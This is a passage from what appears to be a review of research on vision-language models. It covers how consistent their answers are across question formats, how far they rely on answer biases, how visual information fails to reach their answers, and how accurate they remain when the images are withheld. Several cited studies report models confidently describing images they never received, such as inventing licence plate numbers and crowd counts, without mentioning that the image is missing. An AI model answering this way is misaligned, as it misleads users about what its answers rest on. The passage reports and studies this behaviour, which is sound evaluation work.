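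Sterz and colleagues also let any number of the four options be right, including none. Models generally did better when they judged each option separately than when they had to list all the right ones, so asking about options one at a time is not always the harder format.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared formats more directly with ConBench, introduced in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked about the same fact in yes/no, multiple-choice and short-answer form, and compared the answers with the model's own description of the image. GPT-4o had the highest consistency score, 62.2, followed by Qwen-VL-Max with 58.4 and GPT-4V with 55.6. Closed models were generally more consistent than open ones. Gu and colleagues, who later reused part of ConBench, showed that accuracy on its questions is a poor guide to consistency.

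### Negating the question

In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions from existing benchmarks. For example, "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each question has two options, the right answer to the original and one wrong answer, so negating the question makes the other option correct. A model that picks the same option for both versions contradicts itself.

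Averaged over 20 models, accuracy fell from about 80% on the original questions to 50% on the negated ones, the level expected from guessing. Nine of the models scored below 50%, which suggests that they often overlooked the "not" and answered the original question instead of just guessing.

A rough calculation shows how often this would have to happen. Suppose a model overlooks the "not" on a share *s* of the questions and answers the rest as accurately as the originals. If its accuracy is *p* on the originals and *q* on the negated questions, then

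*s* = (*p* − *q*) / (2*p* − 1)

Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, so *s* is about 23%. The small model Molmo-1B fell from 80.7% to 32.2%, so its *s* is about 79%.

Models with nearly the same accuracy on the original questions differed widely on the negated ones. Two open models, Molmo-72B and Cambrian-34B, scored 87.5% and 87.4% on the originals, but 74.5% and 59.9% on the negated questions. Zhang, Su and colleagues call Qwen2-VL-72B the best-performing model, although Molmo-72B scored higher on negation in their table.

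These scores give only a range for how often each model contradicted itself. Molmo-72B must have done so on 13% to 38% of the pairs, and Cambrian-34B on 28% to 53%. Molmo was probably more consistent, but accuracy alone can't prove it because the ranges overlap.

Accuracy on negated questions rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2-VL family, but in the Cambrian family it fell from 55.7% for the smallest model to 50.3% for the middle one, then rose to 59.9% for the largest. A model that ignores the "not" gets the negated question wrong whenever it would have got the original right, so better vision can lower its score.

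The researchers checked 100 of the negated questions and found 97 valid. They also answered 100 negated questions and got 89 right, with nine of the mistakes due to missing specialist knowledge and two to faulty negations. They give no human score for the original questions, so we can't tell how much of the drop people would share. Negation also makes a few questions less clear-cut. One question is what would *not* be affected by an increase in owls, with mice and grass as options. More owls would mean fewer mice, which would also affect the grass if the mice eat it.

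*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* includes a related test that changes a question about size to "Which is smaller?" Agreement with the original question was 48–54%, close to chance. This looks more like guessing than the keyword matching the paper attributes it to, because a model that ignored the reversal would pick the same object nearly every time, not about half the time.

### The same problem as text and as an image

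van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same problems in three forms: as ordinary text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. This benchmark, REST, draws on three existing tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, and adds newly written systems of equations that no model could have seen in training. The models could write out their reasoning. A problem counted as consistent if the model gave the same answer in all three forms, right or wrong.

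Consistency ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. These figures cover only problems whose text the model could copy without a single wrong character. Including the other problems hardly changed the scores, so misread characters explain very little of the inconsistency. The lowest figure mainly reflects weak ability, because DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny solved only some of the arithmetic problems in plain text, almost none in other forms, and almost no equations in any form.

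Most models did best with plain text. On the arithmetic problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 79.4% as text and 50.5% as pictures. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 85.9% in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three, so testing it in only one form would miss many problems it could solve in another. Telling models to copy out the text first helped some and hurt others.

The text and image versions use identical words, so there is less doubt that they are equivalent than there is with rewordings. However, the researchers limited the length of replies and counted any reply without a valid answer as wrong, so a model that wrote more in response to an image could have been marked wrong because it ran out of space. REST also tests whether models can reason about text they have read from an image, which is only a small part of understanding photographs.

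A harder version, REST+, shows each of 1,085 knowledge questions in ten pictures with different fonts, resolutions and colours. GPT-5-mini's consistency dropped to 67.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5's to 65.7%, though some drop is inevitable when more answers have to agree. The font made little difference to accuracy, but most models did better with coloured text than with black, even though the colour doesn't change the content.

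### Comparing equally accurate models

If accuracy determined consistency, two models with the same accuracy would be about equally consistent. Most of these tests include at least one such pair, which allows a direct check.

| Change | Models | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied question (HyperAI) | MIL-nbgao; Kakao Brain | 73.8; 73.3 | 91.8; 77.0 |
| Rewording (Chou and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5; mPLUG-Owl2 | 31.0; 30.4 | 48.5; 36.7 |
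| Kind of mask (Chou and colleagues) | BLIP-2; BLIP-3 | 27.9; 28.0 | 82.4; 40.0 |
| Order of options (Quan and colleagues) | MM-CoT; LLaVA | 91.0; 91.5 | 94.1; 89.1 |
| Equations as text or image (van Sprang and colleagues) | InternVL3-14B; Gemma 3 4B | 73.3; 75.2 (as text) | 50.7; 41.9 |

Two of these differences have simpler explanations. When Chou and colleagues repeated the same question, mPLUG-Owl2's answers were consistent only 58.6% of the time, while LLaVA-1.5's always were. Randomness in mPLUG-Owl2's answers could account for its lower score. On the equations, Gemma 3 matched InternVL3's accuracy only in plain text. It solved 57.4% of them as pictures, compared with 72.7% for InternVL3, so its lower consistency would be expected from its lower accuracy on pictures.

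The difference on hidden objects is harder to dismiss, since both BLIP models always repeated their answers when the image stayed the same. But BLIP-2's accuracy was 28%, so its high consistency comes mostly from giving similar answers that don't match the answer key. Some of these, such as "baseball player" where the key has "person", would be accepted under a looser standard.

The two GQA systems are stronger evidence that accuracy does not determine consistency, because each wrong answer to an implied question contradicts an answer the system got right. Kakao Brain's system missed 23% of the implied questions and MIL-nbgao's missed 8%, though their accuracies were half a point apart. Both are old systems from a 2019 test, and the leaderboard does not show what caused the difference.

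A gap can also occur at high accuracy, as it did for the pair from Quan and colleagues. It was widest on questions with three options, where LLaVA was 85.4% accurate and 74.2% consistent, while MM-CoT was 86.1% accurate and 88.4% consistent. If a model is about 85% accurate in every order, its consistency can be as low as roughly 71%, so LLaVA was close to the minimum.

A less accurate model can also be more consistent. GPT-5-mini answered 89.3% of REST's knowledge questions correctly as text and 87.8% as pictures, while InternVL3-14B answered about 83% correctly in both forms. But InternVL3-14B was the most consistent model on REST+, scoring 72.1% to GPT-5-mini's 67.6%. InternVL3-14B converts every picture into about the same number of visual tokens, whatever the resolution, which may make it less sensitive to changes in appearance.

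As accuracy approaches 100% in every form, there is less room for such differences. GPT-5-mini solved between 95.3% and 98.7% of the equations in each form, so its consistency had to be at least 91.3%, and it was 91.9%. These percentages fit 13 mistakes spread over 12 of the 149 problems, so the model almost never failed the same problem in two forms. The mistakes look more like occasional slips than an inability to solve particular equations.

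## Missing knowledge or a biased way of answering

A model that picks "three" from a list and then answers "yes" to "Exactly four oranges?" has made a mistake, but the contradiction doesn't show why. Perhaps the model never worked out the number and picked "three" by luck. Or it may have counted the oranges in the photograph correctly but be so biased towards "yes" that the count hardly affects its answer to a yes/no question.

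The two explanations predict different probabilities for "yes". If the model has the correct number, "yes" should be more probable for "three" than for "four", even if the model answers "yes" both times. Correcting for the bias toward "yes" should then recover the right answers, but it can't do so if the model lacks the number.

### Moving the cut-off between two answers

To measure the cost of the preference for "yes" or for option B, the developers of *NaturalBench* set aside the printed answers and compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers, a₀ and a₁. The model counts as choosing a₀ if

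P(a₀ | question, image) − P(a₁ | question, image) > τ

Here τ is the cut-off. At its usual value of 0, the model gives the more probable answer. The developers then chose a separate τ for each group of two images and two questions, so that the model gave one answer to two of the four combinations and the other answer to the remaining two.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities of "yes" for the bowls of oranges:

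| | "Exactly three oranges?" | "Exactly four oranges?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with three | .90 | .60 |
| Photograph with four | .70 | .85 |

At the normal cut-off, the model answers "yes" to all four questions and fails the group. If "yes" needs a probability above .75 (a τ of .5), only the questions with probabilities of .90 and .85 get a "yes", and all four answers are right.

This adjustment raised GPT-4o's group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6%. The 39.6% given earlier comes from the model's printed answers. Most of the 16 weaker models in the same test gained at least as much. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores and corrected for guessing, so 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score.

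| | Usual cut-off (%) | Adjusted (%) | Usual, corrected | Adjusted, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 75.6 | .37 | .71 |
| InternVL2-26B | 28.2 | 67.7 | .23 | .61 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.4 | 49.7 | .09 | .40 |

The correction matters because the adjustment makes guessing easier. Once the tester requires two answers of each kind, there are only six ways to arrange them, so a random guess is right 1 time in 6 instead of 1 in 16. Even with the correction, GPT-4o's score nearly doubles, and LLaVA-1.5's rises from almost zero to .40.

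The gains also depend on the photographs. A model that ignored them would give the same probabilities for both, so no cut-off could separate them. When the developers required LLaVA-1.5 to give different answers for the two photographs, it matched the answers to the correct photographs for 86.2% of the questions, where guessing would give 50%. At the usual cut-off, it answered correctly for both photographs only 38.6% of the time.

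But to choose τ, the tester has to know that the group contains two right answers of each kind. *NaturalBench* concedes that this "violates the original task of answering a single image-question pair". A user who asks about one photograph has no second one to compare it with and can't tell which cut-off to use.

### A lean that varies from group to group

No single cut-off for the whole benchmark fixes much of the problem, though a stricter one should if the models simply answered "yes" too readily. The best one raised GPT-4o's group accuracy by 0.2 points, to 40.7%, and none of the 17 models tested gained more than 2.2 points. The search covered yes/no and multiple-choice questions together, so preferences for "yes" and for option B may partly have cancelled out. But about three quarters of the questions are yes/no, so a strong general preference for "yes" should still have shown up.

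The developers also tried to remove bias caused by the question's wording by dividing the probability of each answer by the probability the model gives it without the image. Group accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points for some models and fell by 2.9 for GPT-4o.

Training against the bias towards "yes" had a similarly small effect. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, traced this bias to training data in which affirmative answers outnumber negative ones. They trained six models to prefer right answers over subtly wrong ones, with "yes" and "no" equally common among the yes/no questions. The models then began to favour "no" on NaturalBench, but their group accuracy rose by only 0.8 to 3.3 points.

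A general preference for "yes" therefore explains little of the difference between 40.5% and 75.6%. Most of it must come from biases that vary from group to group. For example, the model may give "yes" a probability above one half for two similar photographs of a fruit bowl, with a somewhat higher probability for the photograph where "yes" is correct. It then ranks the photographs correctly but gets one of them wrong when asked about each alone. The option-by-option results could have a similar cause, since choosing from a list only requires ranking the options.

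Whether such a model "knows" the number depends partly on what counts as knowing. If it had counted three oranges, it should be able to reject "four" without seeing another bowl. If it can only pick which of two bowls better fits "four", it has some information about number but has not counted.

### Attention and the form of the question

In each layer of a model, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. According to *Tinted Frames*, yes/no and multiple-choice questions shift attention away from the relevant part of the image, and this shift is the "principal cause" of lower accuracy and of inconsistency between formats.

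The attention weights of one layer don't show what information an answer uses, because information from the image can reach the answer through other tokens. The researchers therefore used attention rollout, which multiplies the weights layer by layer to estimate how much of the information reaching the answer comes from each part of the image. They applied it to about 10,000 GQA questions, each in open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice form.

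For open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 19% of its attention to the region with the relevant object, but only about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple-choice questions. In the last two formats, more attention went to background areas with little useful content. This difference appeared in the middle layers, where the model combines image and text. Changing the question itself had about three times as much effect as changing the added instruction, such as "Answer with Yes or No".

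Lower attention might be harmless if a yes/no question needs less visual detail. To check, the researchers adjusted the model's attention while it processed yes/no and multiple-choice questions. They multiplied the weights on the relevant region to bring them closer to their level for open-ended questions, and kept the total attention to the image the same. In a separate test, they raised attention to the whole image.

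On GQA, steering towards the region raised accuracy by about 1.3 points, and steering towards the whole image raised it by about 0.2. The gains were larger on V*, a set of about 300 questions about small details in high-resolution pictures, ranging from 1.6 to 2.9 points, or roughly five to nine questions.

Attention therefore affects the answers somewhat, but gains this small do not show that it is the main cause. Three models lost more than 15% of their correct open-ended answers on GQA when the format changed. If misplaced attention caused most of those failures, restoring the attention pattern should recover far more than one or two points. This comparison is rough because the 15% is a share of the answers that were originally correct, while the gains are in accuracy on all questions. Multiplying the weights is also a crude way to restore an attention pattern, so the true effect could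 be larger.

However, the researchers used human annotations to locate the relevant region, so steering gave the model a hint that might help in any format. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) avoided this by using the model's own attention in its deeper layers to choose which regions to highlight, and accuracy still improved in four model families.

Another experiment in *Tinted Frames* points to a modest effect. The researchers trained eight extra input tokens to move attention on yes/no and multiple-choice questions towards the pattern seen on open-ended questions. Qwen2.5-VL's average on four benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 64.0%. When they trained the same tokens only to produce right answers, the average was 62.6%. On MMMU-Pro, one of the four, the full method made almost no difference.

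### Lucky answers and faulty rewordings

The 15% probably overstates how much knowledge the models lose between formats. The test includes only questions that a model first answered correctly in open-ended form, and some of those answers are lucky guesses. GQA's open-ended questions include "On which side is the tap?" and "Is the black umbrella closed or is it open?", which a model can guess correctly about half the time. If it guesses correctly and then gets the question wrong in another format, it hasn't lost any knowledge, because it never knew the answer.

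The test also counts only right answers that became wrong in yes/no or multiple-choice form, not wrong answers that became right. Any model whose answers vary a little will lose some right answers this way, whichever format comes first. A fairer baseline would be to reword the question, keep it open-ended and count how many right answers stay right.

Some of the new questions, which GPT-5.1 wrote, were also faulty. When people checked samples, the answer key was wrong for about 3.5% of the yes/no versions and 5.2% of the multiple-choice versions made from open-ended questions. A model counted as inconsistent if it failed either version, so these errors could account for almost 9 percentage points of a 15% inconsistency rate if they fell on different questions. That is an upper limit from small samples, but errors on that scale would leave much less inconsistency for attention or any other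 mechanism to explain.

### Putting the question before or after the image

Experiments on prompt order give clearer evidence that a model can encode an image well enough and still answer wrongly. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same NaturalBench questions and changed only whether the question came before or after the image.

| | Group accuracy, question first (%) | Group accuracy, question last (%) |
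|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 22.6 |

Four of the five models did worse when the question came before the image. One might expect this order to help, since a person who knows the question can look for the right detail. Image tokens in these models can draw on text that comes before them but not on text that comes after, so putting the question first lets it affect how the model encodes the image. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to almost everything in this order. Its lean towards "yes" is evidently not fixed, because the order of the prompt alone can make it overwhelming.

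The researchers then examined the last position in the prompt, from which the model computes its answer. They took 150 cases in which Qwen3-VL was right with the question last and wrong with the question first. Across the layers, attention from this position to the question peaked at 14.8% with the question last and 6.8% with the question first, where hundreds of image tokens separated the question from this position.

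To test whether the model depends on this link, they cut it in 250 cases not selected by outcome. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points with the question last and did not fall with the question first. Cutting the link to the image instead lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the question first and did not change it with the question last. So the order changes which link the model depends on. These cases are weaker evidence of why one order is better, because accuracy was almost the same in both, at just under 60%, and guessing gives 50%.

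Abhinandan and colleagues provide more convincing evidence with a simple repair. When the question already came before the image, repeating it afterwards raised group accuracy from 27.0% to 35.0%. The repeated question can't affect the image tokens that precede it, so the model encodes the image exactly as it does without the repetition. The encoded image must have contained enough information to answer the additional groups correctly, but the model had failed to use it when the question was far from the answer. Adding meaningless padding left the score at about 27%, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

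Repeating the image as well raised the score to 37.4%, but more than 60% of the groups were still wrong, compared with about 8% for people. Prompt order therefore explains some of the failures but not most.

These results also count against a simple link between attention to the image and accuracy. In the 150 selected cases, answers were wrong with the question first and right with the question last, even though peak attention to the image was higher with the question first (23.7% versus 9.4%). The measurement differs from attention rollout, and high total attention to the image doesn't mean that the attention falls on the relevant region. *Tinted Frames* likewise found that where attention falls matters more consistently than how much the image receives. In Gemma 3, yes/no questions sometimes drew more attention to the image than open-ended ones did.

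### Visual information that does not reach the answer

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the information in their visual encoders, the components that turn images into numbers. The tests covered six visual tasks, including estimating depth and finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another. For the second task, researchers can compare the encoder's numbers for each candidate point with those for the marked point and choose the closest match, without using language. Direct readouts like this did far better than the complete models, which fell to near chance.

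In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu and colleagues considered three possible causes. The first was that the information fades on its way through the model, but they could read it at every layer about as accurately as from the encoder. The second was the prompt, but tuning it helped only a little. The third was that the language model makes poor use of the information. Training the language model further improved the results more than training the encoder or the part that connects the two.

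Other studies suggest that some information is lost or was never there. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about corresponding points improved in the early layers and then declined steadily. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's internal numbers. On a test of object recognition, a probe of BLIP-2's visual features scored 98.0%, while the model's written answers scored 38.0%. But the visual encoders were poor at capturing how objects are arranged. If a model contradicts itself about whether a cup is to the left of a plate, it may lack the information.

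Probes can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Zhang (2026) points out in *Seen but Unsaid* that some readouts receive the exact locations of the points to compare, whereas the model has to find them itself. In one test, models had to find a copy of a marked squiggle among four shapes in a second image. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the questions correctly. A readout given the locations scored 100%, but a probe limited to the position from which the model answers scored 64%.

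A preference for certain letters did not explain that smaller gap, because the probe was still about 21 points ahead after a correction for such preferences. However, when Zhang removed or amplified the signal the probe had read, the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. So the model's output did not depend on that signal, even though the probe could read the right answer from it.

The result was different for photographs. In a task that involved matching corresponding parts of different objects, the probe at the answer position scored 43.3%, slightly below the model's own corrected answers at 46.0%. A readout from the image tokens scored about 16 points higher than the probe. The image tokens therefore held useful information that did not reach the position where the model answers.

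The model has the necessary information but does not combine it, so neither "missing knowledge" nor "biased answering" describes this well. The same can happen with familiar shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name the marked shape and could always find the letter of a named shape. Doing both in sequence should give about 82% accuracy, but the model answered only 63% of the combined questions correctly.

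### What a single question brings out

These experiments support part of the competence argument, because they show that a model sometimes has usable information even when it answers wrongly, and that removing an obstacle can recover it. Repeating the question requires no knowledge of the answer or of how the test works, so a developer could do it for every user, and the recovered answers are a fair sign of what the model can do. But adjusting the cut-off for each group requires a tester who has arranged the right answers in advance. The 75.6% therefore shows what information GPT-4o's probabilities contain, and it would be misleading to present it as the accuracy GPT-4o could deliver.

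Knowledge that a model shows only when a question is put in another format is of little use to someone who asks one question about one image. Consistency should therefore be measured separately from accuracy, even if every contradiction turns out to come from the way the model answers and not from missing knowledge.

The results only partly support the view that models don't use images at all. Adjusted scores could not be far above chance if the probabilities did not depend on the photographs. But a model's answer can still be determined by other influences, even when its probabilities depend on the image. Fu and colleagues found that models inherit the priors of the language models they contain, and that their multiple-choice answers partly reflected those of models given no image.

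## How much of the accuracy depends on the image

If a model correctly says that a cup is to the left of a plate without being given the photograph, its answer is no evidence about whether it can see how objects are arranged. The same is true of a consistent set of answers given without the image. The more accuracy a model keeps when tested without images, the weaker its normal score is as evidence of visual reasoning.

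### Questions that give away their answers

Models have been able to answer VQA questions without the image since the first benchmarks. On single questions about the clipart scenes from 2015, a model given only the question was not far behind the best model that used the images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes how researchers then built balanced datasets such as VQA v2, and later test sets designed to expose models that rely on the usual answers. It also reports that audits of newer benchmarks still found many questions that models could answer without the image.

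Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to exclude questions that language models could answer without the image. MMStar filtered questions from existing benchmarks, and MMMU-Pro filtered those from MMMU. These filters catch only questions that the models of the time could answer. They also test each question separately, so they miss patterns across a whole benchmark. *NaturalBench* found that "yes" is the right answer to MMStar's yes/no questions three times as often as "no", and that "sad" is right three times as often as "happy" when the question is about emotions.

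To test how well a model can do using only patterns in the questions and answers, the NaturalBench paper split six popular benchmarks, including MMStar and MMMU, into random halves. GPT-3.5 was trained on the questions and answers from one half, without the images, and tested on the other. It scored well above chance and sometimes matched a version of LLaVA-1.5 that had been trained with the images. On NaturalBench, where each question has opposite answers for two images, GPT-3.5 trained in the same way did no better than chance.

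This experiment shows how accurate a model can be after training on the benchmarks, and a model without that training may do worse. Some questions need only general knowledge, such as whether the African elephant is the smallest or the largest land animal. But in the benchmark MME, the right answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and a model would have to learn that from MME or something like it.

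A low score without images can also be misleading. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) also uses pairs of images with opposite correct answers. Without the images, most models scored exactly 50%, as any model must if it gives the same valid answer both times. But nearly all of GPT-4o's replies without images were invalid because they did not follow the required A/B format. If software marks such replies as wrong, the score drops whether or not the model could have guessed the answer.

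### Leading models without the images

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues reported testing leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without images. They first wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, each about an image that the models never received. On average, every model answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what language a newspaper was in, it answered Spanish at one setting and Chinese at another.

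GPT-5 checked the replies only for uncertainty or a mention of the missing image. The "mirage rate" is the share of replies with neither, so it measures how often a model fails to point out the problem. A model may fail to do this partly because the question implies that there is an image.

The rate also depends on the prompt. It rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes the same behaviour in models that receive a blank image, or a real image of the right kind but not the one the question is about. The behaviour seems common, as Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models in *Detect Before You Leap*.

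Even when a model declines to answer, the missing image may not be the reason. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested the medical model MedGemma on blacked-out images, with an option to decline among the answer choices. On one set of eye images, the model declined every time, but it never did after that option was moved to another place in the list.

Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, two video benchmarks and three medical ones) and found that the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without images. They call this share the "mirage score". Its averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. The multiple-choice prompts required an answer, so declining was not a valid option.

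### Guessing openly and training on text alone

GPT-5.1 also took three of these benchmarks with a note telling it that the image had been removed and to give its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model answering as if it has an image uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when told to guess. If so, developers who look for faulty questions by asking a model to guess will miss many of them.

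The split across categories is too uneven to be chance, but the explanation is less certain. The experiment used one model and one wording, and the added note also included a request to explain the choice. Changes as small as the punctuation after an option label can shift accuracy by several points, so the experimenters would need to test several versions of both prompts to rule out an effect of wording.

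Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. This is further evidence of hidden patterns, and it suggests that the model had learned something about those benchmarks in training, perhaps including some of their questions.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without giving it the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that such a result means "something is deeply wrong".

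The benchmark is clearly flawed, since its questions give away so many answers. The small model scored high on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray, but it had trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, and nothing suggests that the radiologists had. The result is much weaker evidence about the frontier models, which may have reached their lower scores by looking at the images.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

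A mirage score includes correct guesses. On four-option questions, a model that learns nothing from the text still gets 25% right by guessing. If its normal accuracy is 75%, its mirage score is 33%. The problem is worse for the medical benchmark VQA-RAD, where all 430 questions in the test are yes/no. A model with a normal accuracy of 75% would get a mirage score of 67% on those questions by guessing.

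Asadi and colleagues report how many MMMU-Pro questions three models answered correctly without images. The last two columns are calculated from those counts. The final column subtracts 25 points from both accuracies before dividing.

| | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
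| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

Even after the correction, the models keep between a third and somewhat over half of their accuracy, and the most accurate model keeps the smallest share. These shares are high for a benchmark whose developers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer, but they are well below the headline figure of 70–80%.

The same counts contradict the study's claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy the images added. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. The claim is also false, by a small margin, for the same model on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam benchmark.

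Other benchmarks give a similar or more favourable picture:

- *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested models on questions that combine text, images and sound. With text alone they scored 16 points above chance on average, compared with roughly 45 to 55 points with everything.
- *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) ran 28 models on 1,116 science questions. They answered 35.5% correctly with the images and 21.0% without, and explicitly pointed out the missing image in only 9.2% of the image-free replies.
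- On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark modelled on MMMU, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4%.
- The six open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* lost 34 to 61 points on its basic questions.

A model can also beat chance by repeating a common answer, so chance is not always the right baseline. In no-image controls on 3D reasoning from October 2026, three models answered "3" every time when asked how many floors of a block structure were visible, and were right 43% of the time. On another task, they always answered "0" and scored 51%. The testers also turned a question about volume into a multiple-choice question whose right option was always the third, and one model scored 100% without the image by choosing the third option every time.

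### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing models. The tester runs every model without the images, removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly, and then runs all the models with images on the remaining questions. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions.

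Lucky guesses account for much of the 75% of questions that B-Clean removed. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, so B-Clean would remove more than half of a benchmark even if its text contained no clues.

Accuracy with images on the removed questions follows from the published figures:

| | All 1,730 questions (%) | 428 kept (%) | 1,302 removed (%) |
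|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 72.8 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 68.2 | 67.9 |

The drop of 8 or 9 points for two of the models does not measure how much they had gained from the text. A question that a model can answer without the image is probably easy, so removing it makes the test harder in every respect. Questions with a wrong answer key are also more likely to stay in the test, because models that reason well will get them wrong with or without the image.

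The 428 questions are some of the best evidence that these models use images. All three models got every one of them wrong without the image but answered 67–73% correctly with it. A second run without images would produce some correct guesses, but far fewer. If high MMMU-Pro scores came mainly from the text, accuracy on these questions should have been much lower.

Accuracy did collapse on MicroVQA, where GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63.5% to 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%. Guessing among five options gives 20%, so the images hardly helped on these 240 questions. GPT-5.1 may have scored below chance because it often repeated the wrong answer it had already given from the text. MedXpertQA-MM falls between MicroVQA and MMMU-Pro, with scores of 39% to 52% on the remaining questions. An MMMU-Pro score is therefore much better evidence for a claim about vision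 than a MicroVQA score.

Asadi and colleagues also report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but these changes are too small to mean much. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions. The researchers caution that the method offers "relative rather than absolute evaluation", since the questions removed depend on which models are included. They also do not claim "that all high benchmark performance is invalid".

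### Whether the image matters when the model has it

A model that can guess an answer without a photograph may still use one it is given. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes how much an image supports an answer from whether the answer needs the image. Suppose a model is asked about three oranges and gives "yes" a probability of .60 without a photograph, .55 with a plain grey image and .95 with the real photograph. Its answer is the same each time, so an image-free test classifies the question as not needing the image, even though the real photograph raised the probability of "yes".

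Researchers can also give a model the image and then block access to it inside the model. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B on counting questions. When the model answered directly, accuracy fell if it lost access while processing the question. When it wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy also fell if it lost access during the writing. So this model uses the image for counting and keeps using it as it reasons.

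In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) respond to Asadi and colleagues that when there are few possible answers, a model may by chance give the same answer with and without the image. They therefore blurred the images in seven steps and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. Across twelve benchmarks, three small open models kept 29% to 48% of their answers through the last step, when object outlines were no longer recognisable. Overall accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points, but the unchanged answers were about as accurate as the models had been on clear images.

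That last finding is weaker than it sounds. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in a photograph, about half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right, although overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. If about half the right answers are "no", a model that answers accurately from a clear photograph and always answers "no" without one would produce almost the same numbers. Its original "no" answers would never change and would mostly be right, even though it had used the clear photographs to reach them.

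Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence, using pairs of pictures in which an edit changes the right answer, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 pictures it got right, it gave the same answer after the edit. Its correct answers about normal animals evidently depended little on counting. The failure rate should be much lower for leading models on ordinary questions, because this model is small and the edited pictures come from a dataset designed to contradict patterns models have learned.

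### Looking for mirages inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a model's internal numbers whether a right answer given with the image is still a mirage. They tested two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model replied, without the image, that it could not answer or was unsure. To keep the subject matter constant, they reworded each question four times and looked for questions where some versions got one label and some the other.

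Simple probes trained on these pairs identified the right label 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of the replies was right 45–67% of the time. The probes therefore detect some signal beyond the wording, but for Ovis on one of the three benchmarks, the probe was only 1.3 points more accurate than the text classifier (68.0% against 66.7%).

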